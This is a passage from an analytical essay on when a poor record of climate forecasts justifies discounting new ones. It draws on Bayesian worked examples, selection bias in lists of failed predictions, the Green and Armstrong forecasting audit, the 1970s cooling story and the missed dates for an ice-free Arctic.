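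Carbon Brief asked dozens of climate scientists to check the report and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements. Dessler and Kopp found that more than a quarter of the citations in the chapter on model error were to the five authors' own work. This helps to explain the chapter's one-sided verdict, though it doesn't make the cited papers wrong. Spencer had promised the group would correct its mistakes. Curry, after "skimming" the scientists' review, told reporters she had seen nothing that would change the conclusions, according to DeSmog's *Scores of Climate Experts Condemn Trump Climate Report as ‘Junk Science’*. The department disbanded the group in September 2025.

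### Do the errors lean one way?

Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to understate climate change. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to a scientific culture in which researchers value restraint and demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for less alarming ones. Fear of being called alarmist may strengthen the tendency. Their main evidence is that sea levels rose and Arctic ice shrank faster than the IPCC had projected. They also note that the panel's projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

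Brysse and colleagues concede that the IPCC's 1990 assessment projected too much warming, and that they examined only a small share of all projections. Two of their main sources also used much of the same data. Timing helped their case. One temperature comparison ended in 2006 and so missed the last six years of the slowdown in warming, and their paper appeared just after the record ice loss of 2012. In the same year as their paper, Fyfe's team published a comparison showing that models had simulated too much warming. Brysse and colleagues also counted the rapid growth of carbon dioxide emissions as a sign of understatement, but that growth later slowed.

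The best examples from Brysse and colleagues have a simpler explanation than caution. When scientists can't yet simulate a process, they often leave it out, which amounts to assuming that it has no effect. Leaving out fast-flowing ice or thawing permafrost makes a projection too mild, but other omissions can make it too severe. Alexis Berg, a climate scientist, thinks the 1990 assessment projected too much warming partly because it omitted the cooling effect of aerosols. Caution may still explain why scientists don't add a rough estimate for what is missing, but a list of low projections isn't enough to show that it does.

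In November 2019 the journalist Eugene Linden made a stronger version of the argument in an article headlined "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong". Berg was one of the scientists who reviewed it for Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. Linden said that the IPCC, in its 1990 assessment, had expected climate change to arrive "at a stately pace". In fact the IPCC had projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, which was faster than the warming that followed. Linden also said that the IPCC had called the Antarctic ice sheets stable in that assessment, but it had described West Antarctica as a "special concern", though it considered a major loss of ice unlikely within a century.

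Berg agreed that polar ice had melted faster than early projections suggested, and another reviewer, Lauren Simkins, considered the article's science largely accurate. But the reviewers objected that Linden had collected the low projections and ignored the accurate and high ones. Christy and colleagues did the reverse in 2025, selecting high projections and leaving out those that were accurate or low.

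The errors don't show an overall bias towards too much or too little change. Models have overestimated warming in the upper air, the eastern Pacific and the Midwest. They have underestimated summer heat in Europe and how much the Earth's energy surplus, the energy it gains from the sun minus what it loses to space, has grown since 2001. There is a stronger case that past projections for ice sheets were too low. The ratings below are judgements based on these records, including the global temperature scores.

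| Kind of projection | Record so far | Confidence earned |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature over several decades | Mostly accurate once emissions are allowed for | High |
| Faster warming over land and in the Arctic; heavier downpours worldwide | Right direction, and often about the right size | Fairly high |
| Global sea level over about 30 years | Close in 1995, too low in 2001 | Moderate |
| Arctic summer ice | Right direction, unreliable pace | High for decline, low for dates |
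| Warming of the tropical upper air | Right direction, too much warming | High for direction, low for amount |
| Global temperature over 15 years or less | Natural variation can halve or double the trend | Low |
| Rainfall and heat in a particular region | Good in some places, poor in others | Low until someone has tested it there |
| Ice-sheet loss | Too low in the 1990s | Low |
| Tropical Pacific pattern and Antarctic sea ice | Wrong direction for decades | Very low |

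## When does a poor record justify discounting a new forecast?

A poor record justifies discounting a new forecast when the failures are representative of the old forecasts and the circumstances those forecasts assumed actually occurred. The old and new forecasts must also come from the same kind of source and use the same method to predict the same quantity. Even then, the discount should usually be partial. A single failure that a critic went looking for should barely affect trust in the new forecast, though a complete record full of failures can be decisive.

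### The case for discounting

Few people can judge a climate model for themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He thought that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". The alternative is for novices to try to settle the scientific question themselves, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that this is unpromising, even though it rejects Goldman's framing of the problem.

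Goldman argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present claim may still be able to judge earlier ones, because time makes some claims easy to check. Hardly anyone in 2000 could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such dates right must know something that other people don't. Similarly, a reader who can't follow Hansen's 1988 model can compare the temperatures it projected with those later observed.

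An expert who gains credibility from successful forecasts must also lose it for failed ones. Otherwise experts could be wrong indefinitely without damaging their reputations. A scientist who tells the public to ignore every old failure because the field has moved on is asking to be trusted no matter how often the field's forecasts fail.

The best-known attack on the methods of climate forecasting is *Global Warming* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), in which two forecasting researchers audited the chapter on climate models in that year's IPCC assessment against 140 principles of good forecasting. They found enough information to rate the chapter on 89 principles and judged that it violated 72. The violations they considered most serious included using complicated models where uncertainty was high, relying on how well models fitted past data, and not testing forecasts on data the modellers hadn't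 used. They regarded climate models as expert opinion written in mathematics, and concluded that a forecast of no change would be better.

The audit has obvious weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did all the rating themselves, using software they had helped to develop, and each spent about an hour on it after reading the chapter. They invited other people to repeat the exercise, but nobody had done so before they published. By their own account, only 31 of the 140 principles have strong empirical support. Some of the evidence they cite comes from subjects such as annual sales, where no law like the conservation of energy limits the outcome.

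Gavin Schmidt (2007) replied to an early version of the audit in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*. He said modellers had tested their models on new data, for example by forecasting the effects of the Pinatubo eruption in advance and by simulating ancient climates they hadn't used for tuning. He also mocked the audit by scoring Green and Armstrong on six principles of his own, though he miscalculated their average as −1.66 instead of −1.33. But he allowed that climate scientists might learn something from research on forecasting.

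An audit of methods is most useful before anybody knows the results. In 2007 it was reasonable to argue that a forecaster who ignored good practice would probably do badly, and Green and Armstrong's advice to compare every forecast with a simple benchmark was sound. But the world has kept warming since then, and the benchmark they chose has done much worse than the projections they criticised.

A second complaint is that scientists let exaggerations stand. Goldman warns that a research community competing for money might habitually overstate the strength of its evidence, in a way outsiders would find hard to detect. Pielke (2022), in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, reported that researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day that used the two most extreme emissions scenarios. He was responding to an article by Luke Kemp and colleagues, who called for more research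 on catastrophic outcomes, partly because "knowing the worst cases can compel action". They also wrote that the world was on track for as much as 3.9°C of warming by 2100, citing an analysis that used emissions data only up to 2015. Pielke pointed out that the figure in a newer analysis was 2.9°C.

It's reasonable to study worst cases, and an interest in their political effect doesn't make the results false. But if scientists correct politicians who understate the danger more readily than those who overstate it, the public will hear too many exaggerated forecasts. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that climate scientists' wish to appear unanimous may also undermine their credibility. Some scientists did object to exaggerations, as Maslowski did when Gore misquoted him. Silence from the rest is weak evidence of approval, since most researchers don't check politicians' speeches. Still, the long use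 of the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 shows that the complaint about tolerating exaggeration has some substance.

### How much should one failure count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a report of failure should lower trust in a source. The numbers in this example are invented.

A reader is 70% sure that a source is reliable. If it is reliable, each of its forecasts has a 20% chance of failing, and if it isn't, each has a 60% chance. Somebody picks one of its old forecasts at random, checks it, and accurately reports that it failed. The calculation has four steps:

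1. The chance that the source is reliable and the forecast failed is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
2. The chance that the source is unreliable and the forecast failed is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.
3. The total chance of a failure is 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32.
4. The chance that the source is reliable, given the failure, is 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 44%.

The failure was three times more probable if the source was unreliable than if it was reliable (0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3). This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other.

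Now suppose the reporter quotes carelessly and describes half of the forecasts that didn't fail as failures. The probability of a reported failure is then 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6 for a reliable source and 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8 for an unreliable one. The same steps give 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so belief that the source is reliable becomes 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.24), or about 64%. If the reporter calls every forecast a failure, both probabilities are 1, and belief stays at 70%.

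| What the reporter does | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the source is reliable | Chance that its next forecast succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 70% | 68% |
| Reports a failure accurately | 3 | 44% | 58% |
| Also calls half of the non-failures failures | 1.33 | 64% | 65% |
| Calls everything a failure | 1 | 70% | 68% |

The last column averages the two success rates, 80% and 40%, weighted by the reader's belief. Even an accurate report of a failure lowers the reader's estimate of the next forecast's chance of success by only about ten percentage points.

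A missed forecast should reduce trust more when the source claimed to be more certain. If good astronomers get one eclipse in a thousand wrong and bad ones get three in ten wrong, someone who was 70% confident that an astronomer was good should be less than 1% confident after a single miss. Forecasters who give odds of 80% should expect to miss sometimes. A miss counts far more against someone who calls a chance "essentially zero", as James Anderson did about Arctic ice after 2022.

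Hearing about the same failure many times adds nothing if everyone is copying one account. Similarly, Goldman proves that a second expert's opinion adds weight only if he would be more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who repeats whatever his guru believes doesn't meet that test, and neither does a website that reprints somebody else's list of failed predictions. Agreement among climate scientists is also worth less to the extent that they copy one another.

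### Are the failures a fair sample?

In the Bayesian example, the reporter picked a forecast at random. Critics usually search for failures, which greatly affects how much we can infer from the ones they cite.

Suppose the source has made 20 forecasts and a critic reads all of them looking for one that failed. He is practically certain to find one if the source is unreliable, but he will also find one about 99% of the time if it is reliable, because the chance of 20 successes in a row is then 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Learning that he found a failure therefore lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 70% to 69.8%.

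The complete record would be far more informative. With four failures out of 20, belief should rise above 99%, and with 12 it should fall to about 0.1%. On these numbers, even seven failures out of 20 would raise trust in the source, while eight would lower it. In all of these cases, a critic could show an audience the same embarrassing clipping. This is the problem with collections such as the 2019 list, which doesn't include the number of forecasts the compilers looked through to find their examples.

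People make the same inference in debates about artificial intelligence when they dismiss a warning by recalling an earlier fear that did not come true. Everybody already knew that some fears do not come true, and people have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. An example of worrying too much or too little is useful only to someone who knows roughly how common both mistakes are.

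Defenders of climate science can make the same mistake by choosing a famous success, such as the IPCC's 1995 sea-level projection.

Even a complete record can mislead. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that a top scientist may have a worse record than a mediocre one because she takes on harder questions, and that experts may choose to share their more controversial beliefs because the public finds them more interesting. Huang also built a computer model in which simulated scientists toss a biased coin, estimate its bias, and can see how well everyone has predicted so far. When they adjusted their beliefs towards the beliefs of those with the best records, the group became less accurate than when everyone relied on their own tosses, because they settled too early on the opinions of a few. The model concerns scientists choosing whom to trust, so it doesn't directly show what the public should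 do, but it gives a reason not to rely heavily on a short record.

Forecasts of total catastrophe are a special case because, as Rode and Fischbeck put it, they are "observed only in their failure". If forecasters on ten planets each predict that everyone on their planet will be dead within a decade, and half of them are right, people on the other five planets survive and look back at a failed forecast. If all the forecasters are wrong, people on all ten planets do. Survivors see a failure rate of 100% in both cases, so they can't use that rate to judge whether such forecasters are any good. Philosophers disagree about whether the bare fact of their survival should count as evidence.

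This doesn't excuse anyone who said that humanity would certainly be extinct by 2000, because that forecast was wrong. It also applies only to disasters that leave nobody to keep the record. Most of the 79 catastrophe forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected can hardly have been about such disasters. Plenty of people would have been alive to report a mass famine or an Arctic Ocean without summer ice.

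### Did the same kind of source make both forecasts?

Goldman argues that trust can pass from experts with a proven record to the people they train, because the students probably learn the same methods. Distrust should be able to pass on in the same way. If a research group's forecasts had failed repeatedly, it would be fair to be wary of its former students, at least until they had a record of their own.

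But some such link has to exist. Green and Armstrong's first example of a failed expert climate forecast is from Kenneth Watt, an ecologist, who said on the first Earth Day in 1970 that if present trends continued, the world would be about four degrees colder by 1990 and eleven degrees colder by 2000. They then cite four New York Times headlines and say that the forecasts behind them were all made with a high degree of confidence. One of the headlines, from 1933, is "America in Longest Warm Spell Since 1776", which isn't a forecast. They took the headlines from "Fire and Ice", the survey of climate journalism that Senator Inhofe also used.

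Green and Armstrong ask whether such examples are "merely a matter of selective perception", and answer by citing Philip Tetlock's research. Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics, and found that experts barely did better than non-experts. His record is complete, so it avoids the problem of searching for failures, but it covers only political and economic commentators. Tetlock's finding is a reason to be wary when a climate scientist predicts what governments will do about coal, though a much weaker reason to doubt her calculation of how a given amount of carbon dioxide will change the temperature.

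The source of a forecast shouldn't be defined so narrowly that no failure ever counts against it. A climatologist can always say that another team made the mistake, or that it happened before her time. When an institution publishes an error under its own name, as the IPCC did with its date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, the error belongs on the institution's record even though most of its authors had never seen the paragraph. How much to discount a new forecast then depends on how the error came to be published. The glacier error is a reason to check how a chapter on regional impacts supports its dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt the volume that glaciologists had reviewed.

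### Do they use the same method to forecast the same quantity?

Even one scientist can be good at forecasting some things and bad at others. Green and Armstrong mention the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1956 that energy might be free within a few decades. He was wrong, but the mistake hasn't hurt his reputation as a mathematician.

A bad weather forecast is poor evidence against climate projections, although critics often compare the two. Green and Armstrong quote the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr., who asked in 2007 why anyone should expect to predict climate better than weather, when climate includes weather as well as ice, oceans, vegetation and soil. Weather forecasts go wrong after a week or two because small errors in the starting conditions grow, whereas projections of average temperature over decades depend much more on changes in the Earth's energy balance. Similarly,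 a life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without being able to say which ones. This difference between weather and climate forecasting doesn't prove that climate projections are accurate.

The requirement also applies to successes. The good record of global temperature projections gives little support to a new projection of regional rainfall or ice-sheet collapse, where past projections have been less accurate. Someone who rejects the cooling story because it concerned a different method can't cite Manabe's success with global temperature as support for every climate forecast.

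A broader argument seems to avoid this condition because it treats the whole of science as the source. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had once been successful but that scientists now think were wrong about what exists. They included the theories that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that light travels through an invisible ether. Laudan was arguing against the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is true. Other philosophers have used his list to predict that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false, because most past ones did.

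Laudan's list is a serious problem for the claim that science has found the final truth about matter, but less of one for forecasts, because a theory can be wrong about what the world is made of and still give the right numbers. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on a heat engine's efficiency while thinking of heat as caloric, and engineers still use his result. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but Newton's equations still predict eclipses very well. When scientists replace a well-tested theory, they expect the new one to match the measurements that the old one predicted correctly.

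Scientists have tested the quantities behind the basic forecast of warming in this way. They can measure in a laboratory how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, and they have compared decades of projected temperatures with thermometer readings. A future theory might describe clouds differently, but it would still have to account for past warming. Laudan's examples should worry us more outside the range where a theory has been tested. Newton's equations fail close to the speed of light, and nobody has tested a climate model against readings from a world 4°C warmer.

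### Did the conditions of the old forecast come about?

A projection that assumed high emissions hasn't failed if emissions stayed low. Hausfather and colleagues found that in about nine of the 17 projections they evaluated, the assumed forcing fell within the uncertainty range of the real forcing. In the rest, it was significantly too strong or too weak. The same allowance applies to the ozone warnings of 1974, because governments acted on them.

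Green and Armstrong were impatient with the distinction between projections and forecasts. They counted 37 uses of "forecast" and its derivatives in the IPCC's chapter and 90 of "predict", and concluded that the panel does make forecasts. Their point about the language is fair, but they also recognised that these forecasts were conditional.

However, a condition doesn't always excuse a failed forecast. Watt said "if present trends continue", and if he meant the trend in temperature, the condition doesn't help him. The world had cooled by about 0.3°C in the 30 years before he spoke, so the same trend would have cooled it by only about another 0.2°C by 1990, far less than the four degrees he forecast. And when a forecast consists of extending a trend, the forecaster can't excuse a failure by saying that the trend stopped, because he was predicting that it would continue.

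### Correcting a forecast instead of ignoring it

If a builder always says a job will take two weeks and it always takes three, his customers should add a week to his next estimate rather than ignore it. A regular error is useful because people can adjust the next forecast for it.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a group's past projections of warming have averaged 40% too high, after allowing for emissions, and that the group now projects 2.8°C. Dividing by 1.4 gives a corrected projection of 2.0°C. Accepting the original projection therefore carries an expected error of 0.8°C, while discarding it and assuming no warming carries one of 2.0°C. The IPCC made a similar correction in 2021, when it gave less weight to models that had simulated past warming as too rapid.

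Green and Armstrong's own principles support adjusting a warming forecast better than they support replacing it with a forecast of no change. They advise forecasters to forecast smaller changes when uncertainty is high, and to damp trends as they look further ahead. Someone who followed that advice in 2007 could have projected less warming than the IPCC did. To project no warming, they would also have had to claim that nobody knows whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. Green and Armstrong come close to claiming this when they write that "claims that the Earth will get warmer have no more credence" than the opposite.

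A new forecast can be corrected for a source's past errors only if those errors are fairly regular. If the source has missed in both directions, it makes sense to keep the central estimate and widen the range around it. A wider range is hardly reassuring for someone planning sea walls, because it includes more severe outcomes as well as milder ones. Past projections of ice-sheet loss were too low, so correcting a new forecast for that error would raise it.

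### Why the same evidence can divide people

Two people can follow Bayes' rule, see the same evidence and end up further apart. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, studied how people respond to being told that scientists agree about climate change. A statistical model that allowed for different levels of trust could account for people with opposing views moving in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, which psychologists had often treated as irrational. According to *Rational Irrationality*, active distrust of climate scientists led a small number of American conservatives to move away from what the scientists said.

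In a hypothetical case, two readers each give a 50% chance that a forecast of dangerous warming is right, and then learn that nearly all climate scientists support it. The trusting reader puts the chance of such agreement at 90% if the forecast is right and 30% if it is wrong, so her belief rises to 75%. The suspicious reader thinks that scientists defend one another when they have something to hide. He puts the chance of agreement at 50% if the forecast is right and 80% if it is wrong, so his belief falls to 38%.

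The suspicious reader's arithmetic is correct, but his assumptions also imply that his belief in dangerous warming should have risen to 71% if the scientists had openly disagreed. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of a cover-up and disagreement as a sign that the science is weak isn't following Bayes' rule, because neither could raise his belief. Before deciding that a piece of news confirms their distrust, readers would do well to ask whether the opposite news would have reduced it.

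People's distrust also depends on their experience, and some of it is well founded. *When is it rational to distrust scientists* discusses Love Canal, a working-class American neighbourhood built on top of a chemical waste dump. Scientists repeatedly assured the residents that their homes were safe, and the residents were right not to believe them. Because those scientists had been too reassuring, their record was a reason for more alarm about the next assurance. Such a case gives people good reason to distrust official scientists, but no particular reason to expect the next error to be an exaggeration.

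So reasonable people can start with different levels of trust and disagree for some time. If both sides accept the temperature measurements, their views should converge as the complete record grows. Disputes last longest when one side also distrusts those measurements.

### The cooling story and the Arctic ice

The supposed cooling consensus of the 1970s falls well short of all four conditions. Maslowski's 2007 forecast of ice-free Arctic summers within five or six years, which did fail, comes much closer to meeting them.

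| Condition | The cooling story | Maslowski's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | No: the story leaves out the papers that pointed to warming | Yes, among forecasts of an early ice-free summer |
| Same kind of source | Mostly no: the usual evidence comes from magazines | Yes, for specialists in sea ice |
| Same method and quantity | Same quantity, but mostly different methods | Yes for other early dates, no for global temperature |
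| Conditions came about | Not for Rasool and Schneider's fourfold rise in haze | Yes: emissions couldn't have changed the result much in six years |

A few climatologists forecast cooling and were wrong, and their failures should be counted. Those failures are a good reason to doubt anyone who now forecasts cooling from haze or natural cycles, as Bryson and Kukla did, but a poor reason to doubt forecasts based on the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Once a reader restores the omitted warming papers to the record and excludes the magazine articles, the failed cooling forecasts should reduce trust in a present forecast of warming very little.

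The Arctic forecast deserves to be discounted. No forecast of an early ice-free summer has come true, so critics can't have hidden any successes. Maslowski, Wadhams and others knew the subject well, and their forecasts can't be excused by an unmet condition. With the failure rates from the Bayesian example, three independent failures would cut belief in a method from 70% to about 8%. These failures weren't fully independent, since the forecasters were all reacting to the same few years of rapid melting, so the right figure is between 8% and the 44% left by a single failure. A new forecast that extends a few years of ice loss to a date in the near future therefore warrants scepticism.

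The discount should be much smaller for the later dates that climate models gave, because the modellers used a different method and their dates haven't yet arrived. Several of those models are also known to have lost ice too slowly for each degree of warming, and correcting that error would bring their dates forward. The missed Arctic dates are hardly a reason to discount forecasts of global temperature.
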